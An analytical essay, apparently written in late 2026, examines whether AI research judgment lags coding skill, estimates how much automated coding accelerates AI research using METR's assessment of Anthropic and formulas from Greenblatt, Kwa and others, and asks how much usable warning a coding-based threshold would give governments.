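The comparison is weaker counterevidence than it looks, because a high average score on monitoring may be easy to get. If four out of five training runs need no action, an agent that always reports that all is well will be right 80% of the time but will miss every run that needs action. Neither figure measures how well an agent chooses experiments. OpenAI's numbers show that coding tasks vary greatly, but not that agents are better at judgment than at coding.

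They do undermine the fourth line of the argument, which has AI automating all the coding before any of the judgment. A superhuman coder must handle every specialty, so it won't arrive until AI masters the kind of coding that takes longest to automate. On *TasteVal*, AI already designs small experiments better than experts do. Some of the judgment in AI research will probably be automated before the last of the coding is. The evidence better fits the narrower claim that AI first takes over work that can be checked quickly and with few resources, whether that work is coding or judgment.

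That claim has exceptions as well, such as WeirdML, because companies still have to choose to train a skill that is cheap to check.

### Is the gap an artifact of measurement?

Skills that are easy to check are also easy to measure. Epoch AI warned that the acceleration it had found, mainly in programming and math, might not extend to tasks whose results are harder to check. A skeptic could argue that judgment has improved just as quickly but the tests are too crude to detect it.

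The tests of judgment are crude. TASTE has 92 pairs, too few to reliably distinguish a model that scores 60% from one that scores 65%. For that five-point difference to equal two standard errors, the test would need roughly 770 pairs, assuming the two models' errors were independent. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

The scales also differ, because a time horizon can double indefinitely and a score out of 100 can't. In the *TasteVal* table, the same runs give a doubling time of 3.0 or 14.6 months depending on the scale. So comparing "coding doubles every 3.6 months" with "agreement with experts hasn't moved" can't show how many months judgment is behind.

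However, crude tests can't explain everything. Noise in the TASTE labels lowers the scores of both people and models, yet people still score much higher. Some noise cancels out over many attempts, but none of the evaluations that models designed for METR was useful to its staff.

A better test of the objection keeps the task and the scoring the same and changes only what the AI can see. Jaffe and Sherburn did this with four of the *TasteVal* problems. They hid the scores and the scoring method from the models, which had to find their own ways to measure progress. The final score was as precise as before, so crude measurement can't account for any drop.

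Claude Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models usually built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data similar to what it expected in the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly.

A multiplier that falls by half has lost one doubling. Models have gained a doubling about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If that lost doubling were the only gap between judgment and checkable work, judgment would lag by about three months at the current pace.

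That estimate is very uncertain. Neither drop is statistically significant, because the test had only four problems. The human experts never attempted the version without scores, so their performance might have dropped as much as the models' did. The models also still knew which problem to solve and that a score existed. A researcher choosing a direction has neither a set problem nor a score, and no experiment has measured how much further AI performance would drop under those conditions.

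Benchmarks also overstate how well AI does real coding, which is the opposite of what the skeptic's argument needs. Naam points out that this happens because benchmark designers prefer tasks with clear-cut results. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests, and OpenAI's agents manage a few hours of ordinary work, not a week. AI's real coding skill is therefore probably not as far ahead of its judgment as benchmarks suggest, partly because they overstate the coding.

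### What researchers choose to delegate

OpenAI's success rates also depend on which tasks its researchers give the agents. Suppose agents completed 60% of easy two-to-four-hour tasks and 15% of hard ones in both March and October. If the share of easy tasks rose from 18% to 69% between those months, the overall success rate would rise from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. A shift that large seems unlikely over seven months, but a smaller one could explain part of the increase.

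The figures could just as well understate how much agents improved, because people who come to trust an agent give it harder work. OpenAI found that its researchers delegated longer and higher-level tasks over time. Sorting tasks by length removes only some of this effect, because a three-hour task can be routine or very difficult, and the tasks within each length group may have become harder.

Spending also rose. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, and by the November report the figure was $2,400. An agent that can make several attempts or run more tests will succeed more often with the same model. This is still an improvement for OpenAI, but a forecaster can learn less from it about how quickly the models themselves are getting better.

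The September analysis also left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. Suppose 40 tasks in 100 have no clear outcome and agents succeed at half of the other 60. The published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Judgment tasks are the most likely to be left out, because a session log rarely shows whether a suggested research direction was a good one.

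OpenAI found that every kind of research activity by its agents grew between January and August, but that high-level planning remained a minimal share of the text they produced. This is weaker evidence that judgment lags behind coding than it seems, because planning takes few words. If an agent writes a 2,000-token plan and then 200,000 tokens of code and commands to carry it out, the plan makes up about 1% of its output even though it determined the rest.

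Researchers may also keep the planning for themselves even if an agent could do it, because they enjoy it, their reputations depend on it, and a bad plan wastes far more computing power than a bad function. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. *rTaste* cites a METR assessment of four leading AI companies, which turned up no sign that any of the four depended on agents to choose its research directions or divide up its budget.

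To separate ability from habit, a company could have agents make some of these choices alongside its researchers, record both before the experiments run, and occasionally fund the agent's choice when the two disagree. *rTaste* already does much of this on a small scale by running every proposal. A large company could do it with experiments that matter, but to settle each disagreement it would have to run an experiment that its own researchers had advised against.

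## How much faster research goes when the coding is automated

Suppose AI takes over all the coding in AI research while people keep making all the choices. If research then goes 20% faster, a government that gets a warning based on AI's coding skill still has most of its time left to respond, because research won't accelerate sharply until AI judgment improves. If research goes three times as fast, the sharp acceleration comes by the time AI can do all the coding, and some of it comes earlier, since agents speed up the work long before they can do all of it.

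In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

### When only the coding gets faster

Take a research project that lasts 100 days, 40 of them spent on coding. A superhuman coder does the coding 30 times as fast, so it takes 1.3 days. If the other 60 days of work take as long as before, the project lasts 61.3 days and goes 100 / 61.3 = 1.63 times as fast. In general:

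speed-up = 1 / ((1 − coding share) + coding share / coding speed-up)

Even if the coding took no time, the project would still last 60 days, so the speed-up cannot exceed 100 / 60 = 1.67. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

Making coding only 5 times as fast makes the project 1.47 times as fast, which is about 70% of the largest possible gain. A warning that triggers when AI becomes a superhuman coder would therefore come after most of this acceleration had happened.

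How much faster a project goes depends much more on the share of its time that coding takes up than on how much faster the coding gets. If coding becomes 30 times as fast, a project that was one-fifth coding goes 1.24 times as fast, and one that was three-fifths coding goes 2.38 times as fast.

### Adding compute

Experiments also need chips, and faster coding doesn't supply any. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt uses a simple formula for this:

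rate of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Software progress means improvement in algorithms and training methods. Labor is how fast the staff work, and compute is the computing power available for experiments. The exponents on labor (0.55) and compute (0.45) add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress. Doubling labor alone multiplies the rate by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46.

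If the superhuman coder makes researchers 1.63 times as fast and the company has no extra chips, software progress is 1.63^0.55 = 1.31 times as fast. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers 0.7 for labor and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, as well as the reverse. Progress would be 1.41 times as fast in the first case and 1.16 times as fast in the second.

Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs. If algorithms improve 1.31 times as fast and training runs keep growing at the old pace, AI progress as a whole goes 2/3 × 1.31 + 1/3 = 1.21 times as fast, so a year's progress would take about ten months.

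### When people reorganize their work

The calculation assumes that researchers keep doing the same projects in the same way, but someone whose code takes minutes to write will probably choose different projects. The researcher in the example week might build a tool that inspects every training example, or test two designs that her team would otherwise have argued about. In both cases, extra code replaces some of the non-coding work.

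In the formula for labor and compute, faster staff can partly make up for a shortage of chips. The formula doesn't specify how much the staff speed up when coding gets faster, and it holds compute fixed unless someone changes it. A company may well give its researchers more chips if they suddenly have more to test.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, used a figure published by Anthropic to try to infer how much researchers had gained. Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding were half the work and the other half couldn't go any faster, projects would finish at most twice as fast, so the amount of code merged per day could at most double. So people at Anthropic must have changed what they do.

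Kwa uses a more general formula:

speed-up = [coding share × (coding speed-up)^(σ − 1) + (1 − coding share)]^(1 / (σ − 1))

Here σ measures how easily extra code can replace other work. At σ = 0, the formula is Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, it becomes the coding speed-up raised to the power of the coding share. The table applies the formula to the earlier example, in which coding is 40% of the work and becomes 30 times as fast.

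| How easily code replaces other work | Researchers' speed-up | Speed-up of software progress with the same compute |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (σ = 0) | 1.63 | 1.31 |
| To some extent (σ = 0.5) | 2.21 | 1.55 |
| More easily (σ = 1) | 3.90 | 2.11 |

The same superhuman coder could therefore make software progress 31% faster or more than twice as fast, depending on how well researchers can reorganize their work around it. Kwa thinks σ is at least 0.5. A lower value would mean that Anthropic's staff now code more than 23 times as fast as before AI, yet spend less than 17% of their time coding.

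Kwa estimates that Anthropic's researchers became about 2.8 times as productive, assuming coding is half their work. The estimate barely changes for σ between 0.5 and 2. When σ is low, code is a poor replacement for other work, so researchers wouldn't have produced 8 times as much of it unless coding had become extremely fast, which would have freed a lot of their time. If AI speeds up important code less than routine code, the estimate drops to between 2.3 and 2.7.

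The weak point of Kwa's estimate is that it relies on counting lines of code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the 8-fold increase in lines almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. AI may use more lines for the same function, and an early-2025 METR experiment suggests that developers using AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many. Correcting for that lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2. People also use AI to write code they would not have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include building a web page for watching long agent runs and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single check. Allowing for all this, Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5.

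Researchers can avoid counting lines by giving everyone the same task. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a 1.8x speed-up.

This compares two AI models, so the gain over working without AI is probably larger. But a program can measure how long a script takes to run, which makes the task unusually favorable to AI. The task is also fixed, so people can't choose better projects or waste time on useless ones.

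### Trying more ideas instead of choosing better ones

Faster coding can also make taste less important. In the example week, the team had twelve ideas and could test three. Suppose the three it picked each had a 20% chance of working and the other nine each had an 8% chance. On average, the team would find 0.6 ideas that work, and a team with no taste, which picks three of the twelve at random, would find 0.33.

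Now suppose both teams can test all twelve ideas. Each finds 1.32 on average, so the team with no taste does more than twice as well as the team with good taste did before. Once a team can test all its ideas, how it ranks them no longer matters. Taste still affects which ideas get onto the list and what people conclude from the results.

Something like this is happening at Anthropic. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another said people can "spam 10 ideas" and see which ones work, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the debate.

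But more tests don't always produce more discoveries. One reader of Kwa's analysis said that AI lets their team test more product ideas, but that they find good ones about as often as before. If people already test their best ideas first, the additional ones will be worse on average. In the example, four times as many experiments gave the team with good taste only 2.2 times as many successes.

The main objection is that experiments need compute, which costs money even if the coding is free. Suppose a researcher costs a company $2,000 a day and takes two days to write the code for an idea. If the compute costs $500, free coding reduces the total cost of testing the idea from $4,500 to $500, so the company can test nine ideas for what one used to cost. If the compute costs $200,000, the total drops from $204,000 to $200,000, and the same budget pays for only 2% more tests.

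When experiments take little compute, running many of them can replace good judgment about which ones to run. Anthropic's agents, for example, tried about 150 methods, each taking half an hour on one chip. A company can make more of its experiments this small, as long as the results still hold for large models. It can also use AI to write more efficient training code and catch faulty runs earlier, so that the same chips run more experiments.

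*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats compute as the only input that matters. It assumes that algorithms improve according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

where A is how much better algorithms multiply the value of training compute, E is the compute spent on experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. The formula has no term for labor. If it were right, a superhuman coder would speed up progress only by getting more out of each experiment or by persuading the company to buy more chips.

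The paper compares OpenAI's research compute with the time horizons of AI agents from 2018 to 2025. AI did little of the coding for most of those years, so the history can't show what happens when coding takes almost no human effort. OpenAI's more recent data doesn't settle the question either, because the company's experiments per researcher and computing power rose together.

### What METR found at Anthropic

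The best evidence on how much research has accelerated comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

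Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. METR did have their benchmark scores and the dates when most employees could start using them. Outsiders usually see only public release dates, which can come months after a company starts using a model internally.

METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them, saying it could help other developers go faster. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say where a redaction mattered but not what had been removed, and it concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

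Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score.

| Basis of the estimate | Research acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised it |
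| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analyzing it | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty in the index because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to choose which models to include and make assumptions about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks varies. Changing those assumptions produces the wider range in the table, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

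METR offers two explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or the company may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Either explanation is a reason for caution about the 1.9, since an index that mismeasures some models can also mismeasure the trend. Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is.

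Including the unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made a lasting acceleration more likely. With only the public models, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and then went back to its old pace, as Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of it, and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. Taken simply, that means Anthropic is now going 2 times as fast as before, and would be going about 1.2 times as fast without AI. The 80% is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one told METR that hiring was probably the largest factor.

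### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI did double the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from METR's estimate to find how much faster. Cotra works at METR but wasn't part of the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

Progress depends on both training compute and algorithms. If only algorithms speed up, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the acceleration and AI's share in causing it are uncertain. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers have to keep getting faster to maintain the new pace. Cotra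 roughly estimates that labor would currently have to speed up 10 times to double overall progress.

Greenblatt's numbers imply a speed-up of about 5.3 for the same doubling, without the adjustment for harder ideas. Both figures are far above the limit of 1.67 for projects that are 40% coding. If METR is right and compute stayed on its earlier trend, either AI helps with much more than coding or researchers have reorganized their work a great deal.

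In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. This seems to support Cotra, but METR considers the polls very loose evidence. Employees may have estimated how long this week's work would take without AI, even though nobody would have attempted much of it without AI. A Redwood Research discussion of such surveys makes the same objection to measures that ignore how AI changes what work a company does.

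Greenblatt asks instead how much faster the staff would have to do everything without AI to be as productive as they are with it. His estimate for the earlier Mythos Preview was only about 1.55 times. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, so METR's result was well above his prediction.

### Tadepalli's case for compute

The gap between these numbers would be much smaller if Anthropic had also given its researchers more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it had a strong incentive to do so. When researchers can test ideas faster, each additional chip is worth more, so a company that wants the most progress for its money should increase research compute in proportion to the gain in labor.

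Suppose AI makes researchers twice as productive and the company doubles their compute in response. In Greenblatt's formula, labor then contributes a factor of 2^0.55 = 1.46 and compute a factor of 2^0.45 = 1.37, which together double software progress. Without the extra compute, the researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double it.

Tadepalli divides the credit according to the exponents, 55% to AI and 45% to compute. Dividing the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI in this way gives 44% to AI and 36% to compute, with the remaining 20% still due to other factors. METR's statement about training compute doesn't contradict this, because a company can run many more experiments without training its final models on more chips.

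The argument relies mainly on what Anthropic had an incentive to do. Compute for research was already growing before the acceleration, so it can explain the acceleration only if it began growing faster, and the figures aren't public. One of METR's interviewees did say that ideas and compute were now the only bottlenecks, which at least shows that researchers could have used more chips.

Extra chips may also have been hard to get. Tadepalli assumes that the price per unit of compute stays the same as a company uses more, but the company may have to outbid others for it or take it from paying customers. Barlark reports Tadepalli's calculation that, for AI's share to reach 80%, the cost of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling. If Anthropic was instead just slow to move chips to research, it must have made less than a third of the best adjustment a full year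 into the acceleration. Tadepalli finds that implausible for a company that constantly reconsiders how to use its compute.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as caused by AI. If Anthropic bought more chips only because AI had made them more useful, without AI it would have lost the gains from both the AI and the extra chips. METR could reasonably credit AI with all of those gains. Tadepalli's split is more informative for a government considering a cap on research compute. In the example, such a cap would reduce the speed-up of software progress from 2 to 1.46, even with the same AI.

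The argument also helps explain how coding alone could have produced METR's result. Kwa estimated that coding agents made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. If the company had also increased research compute 2.5-fold beyond its earlier path, software progress would have been 2.5 times as fast, and overall AI progress 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2 times as fast. Without the extra compute, the same productivity gain would make overall progress only about 1.4 times as fast. No step in the calculation requires AI to have research judgment, though the match with METR's estimate may be a coincidence, since the numbers come from different people and Kwa's refers to the spring.

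### Acceleration while judgment lags

AI's judgment probably did lag at the time. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life". Anthropic had said in April that the acceleration came mainly from engineering rather than research judgment. In METR's November tests, models still designed evaluations that its staff considered useless. But some of the gain may have come from help with analysis or the design of small experiments, which AI can already do well.

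So research at Anthropic accelerated while people still made the important choices. If the speedup was close to 2x, a warning set to trigger when AI became a superhuman coder would have missed the start of it, because agents still failed at some of the coding in AI research. A warning set at a one-month time horizon would have missed it too, since the best models could finish only about a week's worth of work on METR's tasks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Cotra reports that Anthropic stated months later, in early November, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

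If the true figure was closer to 1.3, a government might not have thought it worth raising an alarm. But METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, and Cotra expects the effect to compound as each generation of AI helps build the next.

Faster research could also shorten the lag in judgment. If AI needed three more years at the old pace to match good researchers' judgment, it would need 18 months at twice that pace. This assumes that judgment improves faster along with everything else, but METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. If judgment improves mainly through better pretraining, as Greenblatt believes, the lag depends on how much AI speeds up pretraining research, where each experiment can require a lot of compute and a faster coder may still have to wait for chips.

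## How much lead time a coding-based warning would give

A government that waits for AI to reach a set level of coding skill before acting has only part of the remaining time to use:

usable warning = date of the feared event − date AI crosses the coding line − time to detect the crossing − time to act

The gap is the time between the two dates. The lead time is the gap minus the time it takes to detect the crossing, and the usable warning is the lead time minus the time it takes to act. If the usable warning is negative, the event happens before the government is ready.

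### Why the gap shrinks

Suppose that when AI crosses the coding threshold, it would need 36 more months at the old pace of progress before it could do AI research without people. AI coding lets researchers build more training tasks for judgment and run more experiments on how to improve it, so the gap closes sooner. If research goes twice as fast on average, the gap is 18 months. A government that needs 3 months to detect the crossing and 12 more to pass a law and hire inspectors would then be ready 3 months before AI could do the research alone. If research goes three times as fast, the gap is 12 months and the government is ready 3 months too late.

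| Average speed of research | Gap (months) | Lead time (months) | Usable warning (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 36 | 33 | 21 |
| 1.5 times | 24 | 21 | 9 |
| 2 times | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| 2.4 times | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| 3 times | 12 | 9 | −3 |

Doubling the speed of research halves the gap but cuts the usable warning from 21 months to 3, because legislatures still take just as long to act.

The table uses the average speed over the whole gap, which a government can't measure when the alarm goes off. Suppose research goes 1.5 times as fast for the first third of the work, 2 times for the second and 4 times for the last. These stages would take 8, 6 and 3 months, 17 in total. A government that assumed the initial speed would continue would expect a gap of 24 months and 9 months of usable warning, but it would get only 2 months of usable warning.

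The calculation assumes that faster coding speeds up everything AI still needs. One commenter on Greenblatt's Redwood Research article doubts this, and thinks current AI mainly helps companies find sooner what they would have found within a couple of years anyway. By that reasoning, an advance due in 2029 might come in 2028, but one due in 2035 would still take until 2034 or 2035. If AI doubles the speed of only half of the 36 months of work, the gap is 18 + 9 = 27 months and the usable warning is 12 months.

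### How long detection takes

Three months may not be enough to detect the crossing, because companies use their best models internally before outsiders can test them. Anthropic deployed Claude Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, six weeks before its public debut on April 7, according to an August update from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. In 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic had assumed this delay would be about 1.2 months, with an 80% range from about a week to six months.

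Imprecise test results add more delay. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Suppose a government had planned to act at a horizon of 24 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the central estimate would reach that threshold in 3.6 months. The bottom of the interval would reach it in 7.8 months, if the interval stayed proportionally as wide. A government that waited until it was nearly certain would therefore lose more than four months of warning compared with one that acted on the central estimate. A government that acted as soon as the top of the interval passed 24 hours would have acted in March, on a model whose horizon might have been only about five hours.

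### Full automation or a set acceleration

A warning that comes early for one event can be late for another. In *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), METR asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 "superforecasters" (people with strong records of prediction) how likely AI progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. The question treats AI matching researchers and AI progress speeding up as separate events.

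A simple model by Kwa, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), illustrates how far apart two such events can be. In the model, AI does a share *f* of the tasks in AI research in almost no time and people do the rest, so research labor becomes 1 / (1 − *f*) times as productive. Labor is twice as productive if AI does half the tasks, and three times as productive if it does two thirds.

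The share grows with effective compute, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches 100%. Starting from the point where AI does half the tasks, the time it needs to reach a share *f* is:

years = *k* × ln(*f* / (1 − *f*)) / ln 13

Here *k* measures how much more capable AI has to become to take over more of the work, and Kwa puts it between 1.5 and 4.2. The 13 is the factor by which effective compute was growing each year at the start of 2026, the product of a 2.6-fold increase in computing power and a 5-fold increase in software efficiency.

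At that pace, AI would go from doing half the tasks to two thirds in 5 to 14 months, but would take 2.7 to 7.5 years to reach 99%. A government mainly worried about a tripling of research labor would have about a year at most, while one worried about nearly full automation would have several years. Both periods would be shorter in practice, because effective compute grows faster as AI takes over more of the research.

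### Published forecasts of the gap

In the AI 2027 scenario, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence within a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress up to early 2026 had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, the same steps would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, though they expected slower growth in chips and staff to lengthen this period. AI would be able to do research without people before it reached superintelligence, so the gap between full coding automation and full research automation would be shorter.

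The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats coding and research taste as separate stages. The coding stage ends with an automated coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff. The taste stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, whose taste matches the best human researcher's and which makes all the human researchers unnecessary. Three things determine how long the taste stage lasts:

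- how much automated coding speeds up research, which depends on how scarce computing power for experiments is
- how good AI's taste already is when coding becomes automatic
- how quickly taste improves as a company puts more into research

With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43% chance of doing so in under three. He raised these to 30% and 60%, which still left a 40% chance of more than three years. He did so partly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and partly because companies with plenty of AI labor could switch to research that needs less computing power.

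Greenblatt's April 2026 forecasts use a different endpoint. In the appendix to his Redwood Research post, he defines AI R&D parity as the point at which the leading AI company would be better off firing everyone who can program or has done machine learning research than going back to the AI of 2020. People might still be useful then. He uses "full automation" to mean that firing them all would slow research by only about 5%. He gave parity a 30% chance by the end of 2028 and full automation about 26%, so he doesn't expect a long wait between the two.

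His definition of an automated coder comes from the AI Futures Project. *ESNI Tasks Unlock AI's Iterative Superpowers*, a machine-written summary of his post, puts his probability of an automated coder at 11% by the end of 2026, 27% by the end of 2027 and 39% by the end of 2028. For parity, it gives 7%, 19% and 30% by the same dates. If we interpolate between these figures, the probability of an automated coder reaches 11% about four months before the probability of parity does, and 30% about nine months before. For example, the first reaches 27% at the end of 2027 and the second around September 2028.

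| Forecast | Gap | Length |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 scenario, as described by Lifland and Kokotajlo | Full coding automation to superintelligence | Within a year |
| Lifland's, from the AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Automated coder to superintelligence | 30% chance of under one year, 60% chance of under three |
| Greenblatt's, from Redwood Research, April 2026 | Automated coder to AI R&D parity | 4 to 9 months between dates with the same probability, from 11% to 30% |

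Subtracting the median forecast date for automating coding from the median date for automating all of research can give a misleading estimate of the lead time. Suppose automating coding takes 1, 2 or 6 years, each equally likely, and automating the rest of research then takes another 1, 2 or 6. The median date for coding is 2 years away. The nine possible totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years, so the median date for all of research is 7 years away. Subtracting the medians gives 5 years, although the median gap between the two events is 2 years.

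Greenblatt notes that his median dates for parity and for an AI that beats top experts at almost everything are about 3.5 years apart, but his median for the time between them is about 1.75 years, assuming parity comes before 2035. He also expects a shorter gap if the milestones come early. A government that estimates its lead time from the gap between published median dates will probably overestimate it, and by more if the warning comes soon.

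Other forecasters don't expect research taste to lag behind coding. Kwa's model treats the two as one skill because he sees early research taste as continuous with the planning that coding already requires. Its median date for AI doing 99% of AI research is in 2032. With no gap between coding and taste in the model, a coding-based warning would give lead time only if its threshold were set low.

At the other extreme, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. According to Epoch AI, forecasters like Erdil think benchmarks are less informative about how close such AI is, but don't necessarily expect slower progress on them. On that view, coding scores could pass any threshold a government chose while most of the work toward human-level AI remained.

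### How fast the forecasts change

These forecasts can change faster than a government can pass a law. In April 2026, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that every author expected one in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown.

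Some of the instability comes from assumptions that nobody can check yet. Kwa found that the AI Futures Model's forecast for the automated coder could move from 2028 to 2049 depending on a single setting, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier. Lifland and Kokotajlo also disagree about how long a time horizon an automated coder needs. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's site, Lifland calculated that this disagreement alone moves the forecast from October 2028 to December 2029.

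The AI Futures Project has since found other ways to predict when an automated coder will arrive, such as by looking at how much AI speeds up a company's programmers. In August, its forecasters got similar dates from time horizons, this speed-up and company revenue. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the same people chose the settings for all three methods.

### If judgment lags by years

Suppose AI crosses the line when eight years of work remain at the old pace, and research then goes 1.5 times as fast on average. The gap is 64 months, which leaves the government 49 months to spare after it detects the crossing and acts. But a warning this early may lose its effect. If a legislature passed emergency rules in 2027 and people were still choosing the experiments in 2030, legislators would face pressure to repeal the rules, and officials would be slower to believe the next warning.

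Greenblatt's post gives some support for a long lag. AI could automate much more research if it used expensive computing power more efficiently than the best human experts, but he thinks this would take research taste at least as good as theirs. In April, he judged that to be at least several years away at the current rate of progress. A commenter on the post argues that AI companies pay enormous sums for people with research taste instead of hiring many more staff, so better coding won't speed up research as much as people expect.

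High salaries show that taste is scarce among people, but they are weak evidence of how quickly AI could acquire it. Greenblatt's "several years" is also based on the rate of progress in April. If he meant three years and research now goes twice as fast, the wait would be about 18 months, as in the worked example.

### If judgment follows within months

Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first superhuman coder to have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a frontier company. In August 2026, Lifland estimated that the best researcher at such a company gets about four times as much progress from each experiment as the median one. An AI with median taste would therefore have to double its progress per experiment twice to match the best researcher.

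On *TasteVal*, a benchmark where models design small experiments, the compute multiplier has doubled every 3 months since December 2025. If research taste in general improved that fast, the two doublings would take 6 months, compared with 28 months at the earlier rate of one doubling every 14 months. Six months is probably too short, because *TasteVal* gives models a clear goal and quick results, and taste on large experiments may improve more slowly.

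If the gap is six months and detecting the crossing takes three, the lead time is three months. A government that needed a year to act would be nine months late, but one that had already passed a law and hired inspectors could still use the warning.

The November forecasts imply a gap of about this length. The AI Futures Project had calculated in August that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the pace in AI 2027. If that date is right and a superhuman AI researcher follows by the end of the year, the gap is at most about six months. Mowshowitz reports a similar extrapolation by Benjamin Todd from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of the year.

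Some steps may be impossible to rush, however. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project forecast how long AI would take to get from automated coding to top-expert level at nearly everything. In a quarter of his simulations, he set a minimum of six months in case his model left out steps that have to happen in order.

### If research accelerates before AI crosses the line

If the feared event is a sharp acceleration, it may come before AI can do all the coding, as METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic suggests.

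Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate that this much acceleration from AI is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Yet in August, the AI Futures Project had found that overall progress was only 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. If both findings are right, AI is speeding up research at a lower level of skill than AI 2027 assumed. But if the true acceleration is closer to 1.3, AI may not be ahead of the scenario.

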